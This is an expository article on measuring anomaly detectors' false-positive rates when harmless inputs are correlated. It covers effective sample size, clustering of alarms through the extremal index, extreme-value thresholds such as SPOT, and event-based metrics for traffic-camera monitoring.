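# Evaluating anomaly detectors when harmless inputs are correlated

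## What does it mean for harmless inputs to be correlated?

Harmless inputs are correlated when one of them carries information about the others. For example, a street camera sends many nearly identical frames a second, and a company's software may send one prompt template a thousand times with a different customer name in it. An anomaly detector is a program that checks the inputs to another system and flags unusual ones, such as network intrusions, faulty camera images and attempts to trick an image classifier. Most traffic in most deployments is harmless, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often it flags harmless inputs by mistake. Developers usually measure this on harmless examples that they pick independently at random, but the harmless inputs in real traffic are rarely independent.

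A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ that should be high for unusual inputs. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of surveillance-video detectors, uses an image network to turn each frame into a list of numbers. The score is one minus the frame's average similarity to the five most similar frames in a collection of normal footage. The detector flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To choose $\tau$, the developer scores a calibration set of harmless inputs that were not used in training, and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them score higher. Many teams instead choose the threshold by intuition or by looking at plots, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, and these teams cannot say how often they will flag normal inputs. With 999 calibration scores and a tolerated false-alarm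 rate of 5%, the basic method in the paper's software flags a new input if no more than 49 of those scores equal or exceed its own.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that the detector flags, which is $P(s(X)>\tau \mid X \text{ harmless})$ when the unit is a single input. The detection rate is the share of harmful units that it flags. Both rates depend on what counts as a unit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the defender of an image classifier two tasks: to decide whether a sequence of queries contains an attack, and to pick out the attacking queries in a sequence that contains one. A false positive is a flagged harmless sequence in the first task and a flagged harmless query in the second. If flags fall independently on 1% of harmless queries, 63% of harmless 100-query sequences contain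 at least one flag. At the same 1% rate, that share is lower if the flags cluster within sequences.

### Four terms

Inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same distribution and tells nothing about the others, as with coin flips:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\cdots P(x_n).$$

Data can fail to be "independent and identically distributed" in two ways. In a data stream, a distribution that changes over time breaks "identically distributed", while dependence between one example and the next breaks "independent" (*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, 2020).

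Exchangeability is weaker. It requires only that the joint distribution stay the same when the order of the inputs changes, for every reordering $\pi$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}).$$

Exchangeable inputs can still depend strongly on each other. Suppose someone picks one of a city's cameras at random and then takes twelve frames from its archive at random moments. Every order of the twelve frames is equally likely, but the first frame shows which street the camera is on, so it reveals a lot about the other eleven.

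A stream is stationary when its statistical properties do not depend on when one looks. The joint distribution of any window is the same after a shift by $h$ steps:

$$P(X_t,\dots,X_{t+l})=P(X_{t+h},\dots,X_{t+h+l}).$$

Video can be stationary without being exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do and a shuffle destroys that pattern.

Autocorrelation measures the resemblance. For a stationary stream of scores $S_t$, it is the correlation between scores $h$ steps apart:

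$$\rho(h)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_t,S_{t+h})}{\mathrm{Var}(S_t)}.$$

Independent scores have zero autocorrelation at every lag, but scores with zero autocorrelation can still be dependent, because autocorrelation measures only linear association. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) produces autocorrelation artificially by carrying part of each value into the next, smoothing over past values, or adding a seasonal cycle. The Ljung–Box test, a standard check for autocorrelation over several lags at once, detected it in all three cases. Similar effects occur in harmless traffic when an object stays in view, a sensor averages its readings, or inputs vary with the time of day.

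### What shuffling removes and what it leaves

The dependence in these artificial streams is temporal, meaning that inputs close in time resemble each other. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define temporal dependence by the condition $P(X_t\mid X_\tau)\neq P(X_t)$ for some pair of different times $t$ and $\tau$ (here $\tau$ is not a threshold). They add that delivering a time series in random order removes the dependence and yields an i.i.d. sequence.

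Shuffling the inputs removes temporal patterns such as trends and cycles, but it doesn't remove structural dependence, where inputs resemble each other because they share a source, a user, a scene or a template. For example, if an hour of video contains three scenes and we shuffle its frames, neighbouring frames no longer resemble each other especially closely, but they still come from the same three scenes. However many frames there are, the video provides only three examples of how the detector behaves on scenes in general.

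Whether shuffled frames count as independent depends on what they are supposed to represent. Random draws with replacement from a fixed list of frames are independent draws from that list, but not from the wider population of scenes that the camera will record next month. A false-positive rate is normally a claim about that wider population.

Shuffling a test set does not show that the deployed stream is exchangeable. A random shuffle makes the shuffled list exchangeable by construction, but traffic in operation is not shuffled. Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, warns that reordering one recorded dataset does not establish exchangeability, which is a property of the distribution. Interleaving records from different periods can hide temporal dependence, or make exchangeability appear more plausible in a diagnostic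 test than it is.

### Dependence or shift?

Dependence is easy to confuse with distribution shift, where the distribution of inputs itself changes. Suppose an operator calibrates a camera's anomaly detector on footage from nine to five on a single day. At night the image darkens, the scores rise and the detector flags many frames in a row. This is a shift relative to the calibration day, which has no dark frames. But the distribution hasn't changed if the reference is a full year of operation. Night makes up about half of the year and comes in long unbroken stretches, so the frames are temporally dependent.

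Read and Žliobaitė describe a similar case, hotter summers and cooler winters, as "not drift, just part of the concept", because they reserve the word drift (another name for shift over time) for changes that nobody can foresee. Strictly, a stream with a fixed daily cycle is not stationary either, because noon and midnight have different distributions. It becomes stationary if the observer starts at a random point in the cycle, which is the appropriate assumption for a rate averaged over the whole year.

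The data alone often cannot show whether the distribution has shifted. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign exactly once, at a random moment. The two values are equally likely at every moment, so the process is stationary under the paper's definition, which covers only the distribution at single moments. It also satisfies the stricter window definition above. Yet every recording of it contains one abrupt, permanent change. These changes would average out over a thousand recordings, but nearly every operator has only one recording and would report a shift. Sampling more often does not help much, because extra frames from the same minute repeat the same information, and a longer window mixes in whatever has changed in the meantime.

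The two notions also overlap formally. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) has a lemma that a stream with drift also exhibits temporal dependence. Intuitively, if the distribution changes at an unknown time, recent inputs are evidence about which distribution now applies, and therefore about the next input.

An operator can name the period and conditions that count as harmless, and calibrate on a sample of those. This choice determines how a given frame is scored in a test. In *STREAM-OOD*, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth (2026) collected 1,440 hours of video from 30 New York intersections and labelled 701 of those hours as sustained shifts, with lasting rain among the conditions that the detector should report. An alarm during a rainy afternoon is correct under these labels, but it would be a false positive for an operator who counts rain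 as normal.

Confusing correlation with distribution shift matters in practice, because a shift can change the false-positive rate of even the simplest detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calibrated detectors once on training data, aiming for a false-positive rate of 10% per input. The rate on harmless test data was 19.4% because the spread of the inputs' features differed between the two sets, a problem that more independent training examples would not have fixed.

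### Where the independence assumption enters

The score itself can depend on an assumption that harmless inputs are independent. For example, some detectors treat many similar queries as a sign of attack, which makes sense only if harmless users seldom repeat themselves. Lee and colleagues note that clean surveillance video contains many similar frames, which such a detector could wrongly flag. They instead examine the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each frame, which they expect to be independent over time when the frames are clean. That expectation is doubtful for consecutive frames of one scene.

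Correlation can also affect the threshold. A thousand calibration frames from one afternoon determine the threshold about as well as a much smaller number of independent frames would, and that smaller number is the effective sample size. The threshold will be high if the afternoon included an unusual but harmless scene. Otherwise it will be low, and the next such scene will cause a run of false alarms. The formula that converts a quantile of the calibration scores into a nominal error rate does not account for this effect.

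Finally, correlation affects the test set and its error bars. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* reports each detector's AUC, the probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal one, with a 95% interval computed from 1,000 resamples of individual frames. At the ten frames a second that the paper assumes elsewhere, a one-minute scene contains 600 frames. The intervals are very probably too narrow, because the resampling treats those frames as independent even though they come from the same scene.

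When records are correlated, test results also depend on which stretch of the data the developer holds out. CICIDS2017 is a public dataset of five days of network traffic, with very different amounts of attack traffic on different days. Youssef arranged the same 1.6 million of its records in two orders and each time reserved the last 15% for testing. The two test sets shared only 78,000 of their 240,000 records each, attacks made up 68% of one and 25% of the other, and the ranking of two detectors reversed. The ranking did not reverse on the shared records. Youssef therefore attributes the reversal to which records were in the test set, not to the order in which the detectors processed their history. This assumes that history matters no more for the unshared records than for the shared ones.

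### Detectors with and without memory

How much harm dependence does depends mostly on whether the detector keeps any memory of earlier inputs. A stateless detector scores each input alone against a fixed threshold. Its expected share of flagged harmless inputs over a stretch of length $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s(X_t)>\tau\}\right]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}P(s(X_t)>\tau)=P(s(X)>\tau).$$

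The first step holds for any random variables, dependent or not, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The second step requires only that each $X_t$ has the same distribution, which stationarity guarantees. So with a fixed threshold and a stationary stream, correlation does not change a stateless detector's average false-positive rate, though it does affect how far the rate over a particular stretch can stray from that average.

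A stateful detector's verdict depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Its false-positive rate therefore depends on the joint distribution of several inputs, which changes when the inputs are correlated.

Twelve harmless frames, four from each of three scenes, are enough to show the difference. The scenes are a bright street, an overcast street and a street at dusk. The stateless detector flags any frame that scores above 0.75. The stateful detector flags a frame when its score and the two before it all exceed 0.6.

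| Order of arrival | Scores | Stateless flags | Stateful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene by scene | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffled | 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 2 | 0 |

The stateless detector flags the frames with scores 0.9 and 0.8 regardless of order. The stateful detector flags the last two dusk frames when the scenes arrive in order, but it flags nothing after this shuffle. Most shuffles give the same result. Of the 495 ways to place four dusk frames in twelve positions, 414 produce no stateful flags, 72 produce one, and 9 produce two. A developer who tests the stateful detector on shuffled frames will therefore usually see no false alarms.

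The gap persists in the long run. Suppose each scene independently has a one-in-three chance of being at dusk, with four frames to a scene as before. The stateless detector flags one frame in six, whether the frames arrive scene by scene or as independent draws. With independent draws, the stateful detector flags a frame only when it completes a run of three dusk frames, which happens at $(1/3)^3$, or 3.7% of positions. When the frames arrive in scenes, it flags the third and fourth frames of every dusk scene, and also the first two if the previous scene was at dusk. This averages to 22% over the four positions, six times the rate for independent draws, even though individual frames have the same distribution in both cases.

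Correlation can lower the false-alarm rate as well as raise it, depending on how the detector uses past scores. For example, a detector that flags any jump of more than 0.25 from the previous score raises no alarms on the ordered frames in the table and eight on the shuffled ones.

Some detectors also use their own scores to decide which inputs to remember. Balachandran studied detectors that add the most unusual inputs to a dictionary of outliers and score later inputs against it. When real outliers are rare and arrive in bursts, long stretches contain only harmless inputs. The detector then fills the dictionary with harmless inputs and gives similar ones higher scores. When outliers made up 10% of the stream or less, updating the dictionary lowered AUC by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates. These experiments tested bursts of outliers rather than bursts of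 similar harmless inputs, but the same feedback loop would probably affect those too.

It is not always obvious whether a detector is stateless. ECOD, a widely used method, scores a record by how far it lies in the tails of the data. Youssef found that the implementation in the software library PyOD recomputes those tails from the training data plus the batch being scored, so a record's score depends on the other records in its batch. The measured effect was small, with the area under the precision–recall curve changing by 0.003 when only the accompanying batch changed. Still, the guarantee for stateless detectors does not strictly apply to this implementation, and a developer would learn this only by reading the code or by scoring the same record in two different batches.

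## How does correlation affect a detector that judges inputs one at a time?

Correlation doesn't change a stateless detector's average false-positive rate, but it can make a single test very misleading, and developers usually run only one. At a rate of 1% per frame, a test on 10,000 harmless frames gives 100 false alarms on average. If the frames are independent, about 95% of tests will give between 80 and 120. If they are strongly correlated, most tests might give none and an occasional test several thousand. In use, the false alarms may also come in long runs, or always from the same camera.

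### How precise is a measured false-positive rate?

Let $I_t$ be 1 if the detector flags harmless input $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the true false-positive rate per input. The measured rate is $\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t I_t$. Its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of flags, divided by $n^2$. Each flag has variance $p(1-p)$, and a stretch of $n$ inputs contains $n-h$ pairs that are $h$ steps apart, so for a stationary stream

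$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{h=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\rho_I(h)\right].$$

Here $\rho_I(h)$ is the autocorrelation of the flags, which can differ a lot from that of the scores. The factor in square brackets is the variance inflation, which equals 1 for independent inputs. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size. For example, if $\rho_I(h)=0.9^h$, the factor approaches $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9)=19$ on a long stream, so 19,000 frames measure the rate about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones.

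Many test sets consist of separate clips, conversations or users. Suppose the clips are independent of each other, each has $m$ frames, and any two flags within a clip have correlation $\rho$. Each flag is then correlated with the $m-1$ others in its clip and with nothing else, and the inflation factor becomes

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If a test set has 10,000 harmless frames from 100 clips of 100 frames each, with $\rho=0.5$, the variance is inflated by a factor of $1+99\times0.5=50.5$ and the effective sample size is about 198. At a true false positive rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for independent frames.

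Adding frames from the same clips barely increases the effective sample size. Going from 100 to 1,000 frames per clip raises it only from 198 to 199.8, and ten frames per clip already give 182. It can never exceed the number of clips divided by $\rho$, which is 200. A developer who wants a more precise estimate needs more clips.

The difference matters most when a test produces no false alarms. If the frames are independent, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. This "rule of three" gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.03% on the false-alarm rate for 10,000 frames. Using the effective sample size instead gives $3/198$, or about 1.5%, which is about fifty times higher.

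The 1.5% limit is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size matches the variance of the measured rate, not the probability of seeing no alarms. Two models with the same $\rho=0.5$ can give different limits. If the detector flags about half the frames in a few bad clips and none in the rest, the limit is near 1.5%. If the clips' rates follow a beta distribution, under which many clips have a small but non-zero rate, the limit is about 0.6%.

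A test without alarms also gives no information about $\rho$. The developer could estimate $\rho$ by lowering the threshold until some frames are flagged, though the correlation may be different at that threshold. A more cautious option is to treat each clip as one unit. If none of 100 independent clips contains a flagged frame, then at 95% confidence at most about 3% of all such clips contain one. If the clips are equally long, the share of flagged frames can't exceed the share of clips that contain one, so the 3% limit applies to frames too, whatever the correlation within clips.

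### Clusters of alarms and the extremal index

Extreme values tend to occur alone in an independent sequence but can cluster in a serially dependent one, as Ferro (2003) explains in *Statistical Methods for Clusters of Extreme Values*. For an anomaly detector, the relevant extremes are harmless inputs that score above the threshold, so a cluster of them is a run of false alarms.

The extremal index $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures this clustering. Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, defines it through the chance of seeing no exceedance at all. Suppose the threshold $u_n$ rises with the length $n$ of the sequence, so that the expected number of exceedances approaches a fixed value $\tau$. For independent scores, the probability of no exceedance approaches $e^{-\tau}$. For a stationary sequence with extremal index $\theta$,

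$$P\big(\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)\le u_n\big)\to e^{-\theta\tau}.$$

If a camera sends every frame twice, for instance, the $\tau$ expected exceedances come in $\tau/2$ pairs, and $\theta=1/2$. Leadbetter also gives an example, due to L. de Haan, in which random shocks arrive at every step and fade by a constant factor. Each value in the sequence is the largest of the faded shocks so far. If shocks keep 90% of their size at each step, $\theta=0.1$, because one very large shock keeps the sequence above the threshold for a while.

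Leadbetter proves that, if distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent, the positions of the clusters approach a Poisson process with an average of $\theta\tau$ clusters. The clusters therefore behave like independent rare events, although the alarms within each cluster are dependent. Under mild further conditions, the mean cluster size is $1/\theta$, because an average of $\tau$ exceedances fall into an average of $\theta\tau$ clusters.

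If a camera sends 10 harmless frames a second to a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame, the detector flags an average of 36 of the 36,000 frames each hour. With $\theta=0.1$, these form about 3.6 alarm episodes of ten frames each. Whether the operator should count 36 alarms or 3.6 depends on the consequences of each one, which the next section discusses. Clustering also makes short trials misleading. A ten-minute trial produces 6 flagged frames on average. The probability that it passes without a false alarm would be $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, if the frames were independent, but it is $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%, with $\theta=0.1$.

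Clusters have a mean size of $1/\theta$ when each cluster is counted once. Janßen and Segers (2024), in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*, show that the cluster around a randomly chosen exceedance is at least as large on average, because long clusters contain more exceedances. If a cluster has the same chance of continuing after each flagged frame, the two means are $1/\theta$ and $2/\theta-1$, or 10 and 19 frames when $\theta=0.1$. An analyst who picks flagged frames at random from a log and watches the surrounding footage will overestimate the average length of an episode.

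The larger of these means is also the variance inflation from the previous subsection. If a Poisson number of clusters have independent sizes $S$, the total number of alarms has a variance $\mathbb{E}[S^2]/\mathbb{E}[S]$ times its mean. Janßen and Segers prove that this ratio equals the mean size of the cluster around a random exceedance. This explains the earlier factor of 19 for flags with autocorrelation $0.9^h$. In the camera example, the hourly number of flagged frames has a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of about 26, compared with 6 if the frames were independent.

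The extremal index $\theta$ describes clustering in the limit of ever higher thresholds, and it can mislead at the thresholds operators use. Leadbetter notes that, under a very weak condition on their autocorrelation, stationary Gaussian sequences have $\theta=1$, meaning no clustering in the limit. But suppose neighbouring Gaussian scores have a correlation of 0.9. At a threshold that 1% of scores exceed, 54% of exceedances are immediately followed by another. Even at a threshold that one score in a million exceeds, about a quarter are. Estimating the clustering at the operating threshold is therefore better than relying on a theoretical value of $\theta$.

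The simplest estimate of $\theta$ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances. The runs estimator, one of several in *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), treats two clusters as distinct if at least $l$ consecutive values at or below the threshold separate them. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* apply such a rule, with a separation parameter of 10, to the squared returns of a financial series. The 429 exceedances of the 95% quantile fall into 134 clusters, so the estimate of $\theta$ is 0.31 and the average cluster has just over three exceedances.

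The result depends on $l$, because a longer required gap merges more clusters and lowers the estimate. Ferro and Segers proposed an estimator in 2003 that needs no such choice, as *On the estimation of the extremal index based on scaling and resampling* (2010) points out. It uses the times $T$ between successive exceedances. After rescaling to a mean of 1, these times have a simple limiting distribution. With probability $1-\theta$ the time is zero, because the next exceedance belongs to the same cluster, and otherwise it is exponential with mean $1/\theta$. The mean of the squared rescaled time is then $\theta\times 2/\theta^2=2/\theta$, which gives

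$$\theta=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[T]^2}{\mathbb{E}[T^2]}.$$

An operator can compute a basic version of this from the timestamps of the alarms alone, provided that the log contains only false alarms.

These methods assume a stationary stream, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) cites earlier work on how hard it is even to define $\theta$ without that assumption. If a camera's scores rise at night, the long gaps between nights would look like strong clustering. Separate estimates for day and night would be easier to interpret.

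### Thresholds from extreme value theory

Developers can also use extreme value theory to set the threshold. A developer who wants the level that one score in 10,000 exceeds, but has only 1,000 calibration scores, can't find it by counting and has to extrapolate. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $t$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) used this result in a method called SPOT.

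SPOT starts with about 1,000 scores, sets $t$ at their 98% quantile and fits the distribution to the 20 or so scores above it, known as peaks. For a target rate $q$, it then sets the alarm threshold at

$$z_q\simeq t+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat\gamma}\left(\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\hat\gamma}-1\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of scores, $N_t$ is the number of peaks, $\hat\sigma$ is the fitted scale and $\hat\gamma$ describes how heavy the tail is. SPOT flags later scores above $z_q$ and leaves them out of the model. When a score falls between $t$ and $z_q$, it adds the score to the peaks and refits. SPOT is therefore not strictly stateless, because earlier scores move the threshold, but each verdict still compares a single score with the current threshold.

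Siffer and colleagues state the problem for i.i.d. observations and leave other observations to future work. They checked the threshold's accuracy on independent draws from a normal distribution. They also ran SPOT on recorded network traffic, with the target rate $q$ set to 1 in 10,000 per 50-millisecond window. They flagged every flow (a summary of related packets) in the windows that exceeded the threshold, which gave a detection rate of 86% with less than 4% false positives. This doesn't test whether SPOT achieves its target rate on correlated data, because the target rate is per window and the false positives are counted in flows. Harmless flows also count as false positives if they share a flagged window with an attack.

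Correlation does not bias $N_t/n$ as an estimate of how often scores exceed a fixed $t$, for the same reason that it doesn't bias a measured false-positive rate. But correlated peaks contain less information than independent ones. The fitting procedure multiplies the probabilities of the peaks as if they were independent, even though with $\theta=0.1$ the 20 initial peaks come from about two episodes. The extrapolation then depends largely on how high the scores happened to rise in those two episodes.

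Developers have nevertheless applied these thresholds to many kinds of time series. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) applies SPOT to anomaly scores from household electricity meters and repeats the i.i.d. assumption, although consecutive readings of electricity use are correlated. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) uses the peaks-over-threshold method to detect signalling storms in mobile networks, and *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses SPOT to turn its anomaly scores into alarms. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023) says that SPOT avoids assumptions about the data's distribution. SPOT does assume little about the distribution's shape, but it still assumes that the data are independent.

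Statisticians usually decluster correlated peaks, as *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) notes. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a road-safety study, describes the procedure. A cluster ends once $\kappa$ consecutive observations fall below the threshold. The analyst keeps only the highest observation in each cluster and fits the generalized Pareto distribution to those maxima. If $\kappa$ is too small, neighbouring maxima are still dependent, and if it is too large, few maxima remain. In the financial example above, declustering reduces the number of values used in the fit from 429 to 134.

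Declustering can change what the target rate $q$ means without the developer noticing. In Leadbetter's limit, clusters that reach a level $v$ start at a rate of $\theta P(X>v)$ per input. The $\theta$ cancels when we compute the share of clusters exceeding $t$ that also reach $v$, which is $P(X>v)/P(X>t)$. Cluster maxima therefore have the same tail as individual peaks, and the developer can use parameters fitted to the maxima in the formula for $z_q$. However, $N_t$ must still count all peaks if $q$ is the share of inputs to flag. If the developer replaces it with the number of clusters, $q$ becomes the number of alarm episodes per input. At $\theta=0.1$, the detector would then flag ten times as many inputs as the developer might expect.

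*Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) sets a threshold for dependent stationary scores by controlling the probability $\alpha$ of any exceedance in a whole stretch of data. It resamples the scores to fit the tail, then uses the original sequence to account for clusters of exceedances. By Leadbetter's formula, a 5% chance of any false alarm allows 0.05 expected exceedances if the scores are independent, but 0.5 if $\theta=0.1$. A threshold that ignores clustering would be higher than this target requires, so the detector would miss more anomalies.

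### When a few sources cause most of the false alarms

A run of false alarms can last indefinitely. If a camera faces a reflective window, for example, its detector may flag every frame for as long as the camera stays there. If this happens to one camera in a hundred and the other 99 never cause a false alarm, the average false-positive rate is 1% per frame.

Suppose each source has its own false-positive rate $p_i$, these rates average $p$, and the flags from a given source are otherwise independent. The correlation between two flags from the same randomly chosen source is then

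$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is the same $\rho$ as in the inflation factor $1+(m-1)\rho$, so unequal rates across sources also make a test less precise. If the detector has flagged one harmless input from a source, it will flag another from the same source with probability $p+\rho(1-p)$. When the average rate $p$ is 1%, this probability is 1% if all sources have the same rate, 50.5% if $\rho=0.5$, and 100% with the single bad camera.

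A test on 10 of the 100 cameras has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, in which case the measured rate is 0%. If the test includes the bad camera, the measured rate is 10%. These estimates average out to the true rate of 1%, but no single test gives that figure, however many frames the developer collects from each camera. In a large fleet where 1% of cameras behave this way, a test needs about 300 randomly chosen cameras to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad camera.

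Concentration matters even more when the sources are people. Suppose a company screens the prompts of 100 employees, who each send 100 harmless prompts a day, and blocks 1% of them. If the false alarms fall independently on everyone, a typical employee loses about one prompt a day and can rephrase it. If they all fall on one employee, she can't use the system at all. Her false-positive rate is 100% and everyone else's is 0%, so the company's average of 1% doesn't match any employee's rate. Rephrasing may not help her, because the cause could be her dialect, a template she has to use, or the subject of her job.

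She may also look guilty to a reviewer who assumes that flags are independent. The reviewer would calculate that a harmless user has a one in ten billion chance of getting five flags on five prompts, and might suspend her account. The true chance in this example is one in a hundred, the same as for a single flag. Any harmless user whose first prompt triggers the detector will trigger it every time, so the four later flags add no evidence against her.

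An operator can look for this pattern by calculating each user's false alarm rate, but some users will have several false alarms by chance. If every harmless user had a 1% false alarm rate and sent 100 independent prompts, about 3 in 1,000 would get five or more flags. If 30 in 1,000 do, the false alarms are concentrated on particular people.

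## How should false alarms be counted on a continuous stream?

The best way to count false alarms depends on their consequences. If a person investigates every alarm, the number of alarm episodes per hour is usually the most useful figure, because the person can check a run of neighbouring flags together. If the system blocks flagged inputs automatically, the share of inputs flagged matters more, because every harmless input blocked is a loss. When flags are independent, the choice of measure hardly affects which of two detectors looks better, because the one that flags fewer inputs also raises fewer alarms per hour and takes longer to raise its first. When flags are correlated, however, switching measures can reverse the ranking.

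### One set of alarms in six units

Suppose four cameras each record six hours of harmless footage at one frame per second, which makes 86,400 frames. Detector A reacts to a reflection that appears on camera 1 after two hours and lasts twelve minutes. During the reflection, A repeatedly flags 20 frames and then passes 10. It flags nothing else. Detector B flags twelve single frames when headlights shine into a lens, three on each camera and always at least an hour apart.

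| Unit | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames flagged | 480 of 86,400 (0.56%) | 12 of 86,400 (0.014%) | B |
| One-hour clips with a flag | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 | A |
| Cameras with a flag | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | A |
| Alarms per hour, counting every unbroken run | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Alarm episodes per hour, merging runs less than a minute apart | 0.04 | 0.5 | A |
| Estimated mean time to the first false alarm | 20 hours | 1 hour | A |

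A guard who checks the camera after each alarm would prefer A, as long as the software merges the flickering flags into one alarm. If the system instead withholds flagged frames from a program that counts cars, A removes eight minutes of data and B removes twelve seconds.

The false-alarm rate per sequence depends on how long the sequences are. B flags half of the one-hour clips but all of the six-hour recordings. Rates per user have the same problem, because heavy users have more chances to trigger a false alarm, so they need to be measured over a fixed period or number of prompts.

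Research on detecting changes in a stream often uses the mean time to false alarm, which is the average time a detector runs before its first alarm when no change happens. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a detector that monitors a vehicle's prediction errors for changes. The developer specifies a target mean time to false alarm and calibrates the threshold to achieve it.

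Even if some recordings end without an alarm, one can estimate this time by adding up how long each camera ran before its first alarm or the end of its recording, then dividing by the number of cameras that had an alarm. For A this gives (2 + 6 + 6 + 6)/1 = 20 hours. If B's first alarms come after 30, 45, 75 and 90 minutes, its estimate is one hour. The method assumes that alarm episodes start at a constant rate. A's estimate depends on a single episode, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 4 to 790 hours.

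The mean time to false alarm also leaves out everything after the first alarm. If an operator restarts A after each alarm while the reflection is still there, A will alarm again within seconds. The operator then gets 24 alarms in 24 camera-hours, or one per hour, even though the mean time to false alarm is 20 hours.

Converting a rate per frame into a waiting time requires the extremal index $\theta$ from the previous section. If a detector flags a share $p$ of harmless frames and receives $r$ frames a second, the mean time to the first false alarm is about $1/(\theta p r)$ seconds. At ten frames a second and $p=0.1\%$, this time is 100 seconds for independent frames and about 17 minutes for $\theta=0.1$.

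### The event metrics of STREAM-OOD

Khalili and colleagues count alarms by event in STREAM-OOD, their monitor for traffic cameras. An event is an unbroken period that the labels mark as a shift, such as lasting rain or a tilted camera. An alert is an unbroken period in which the detector is in alarm. They define four metrics:

- False alarms per hour: the number of alerts that overlap no event, divided by the hours of normal video.
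- Time to detect: the number of frames from the start of an event to the first frame of it that an alert covers, averaged over events. A missed event counts with its full length.
- Fragmentation: the number of separate alerts that overlap an event, averaged over events.
- Stability: the share of an event's duration that alerts cover, averaged over events.

A detector that is always in alarm is useless, but it can get a perfect score on all four metrics. It produces one endless alert per camera. As long as each camera has at least one event, that alert overlaps an event and so does not count as false. The detector then has no false alarms, no delay, a fragmentation of 1 and a stability of 1. For the same reason, an alert that starts hours before an event and continues into it does not count as a false alarm.

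Khalili and colleagues present these metrics as a complement to AUC and the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous frames. Those two measures describe how well the scores separate frames, so they would not show that an alert goes on too long, but the share of normal time that the detector spends in alarm would. Average fragmentation can also mislead, because a missed event counts as zero and lowers the average.

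Of the 1,440 hours of video from the 30 intersections, 739 are normal. The 679 annotated events last from about three minutes to more than twelve hours, and the longest typically come from construction work. The team created some events artificially by adding tilted views and partly covered lenses to real footage.

The paper's supplement compares several ways of turning frame scores into alerts. One is CUSUM, a classical method that accumulates evidence of a change. The others use a hazard, the assumed probability that conditions change at a given moment. The hazard can be a constant, or a small neural network can estimate it from recent scores.

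| Method | Time to detect | False alarms per hour | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Tuned fixed hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Learned hazard, unseen intersections | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The learned hazard raises 24% fewer false alarms than the tuned fixed hazard, its closest competitor, and detects events sooner. The 27% reduction that Khalili and colleagues quote is relative to the untuned hazard. Some of the advantage may come from training the neural network on labelled changes at 20 of the intersections. Its false-alarm rate was only slightly higher at the ten unseen intersections, but the supplement has no figures for the other methods there. The supplement also has no figures for a fixed threshold on single frames, so these results don't show how many false alarms any of the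 methods would avoid compared with a stateless detector.

Even the best rate, 1.6 false alarms per hour of video, would give one person watching 30 cameras in normal conditions $30\times1.6=48$ false alarms an hour, or one every 75 seconds. At the same rate, all 739 normal hours would produce about 1,180 false alerts. At 1.3 alerts per event, the 679 events would produce about 880 alerts, so more than half of all alerts would be false.

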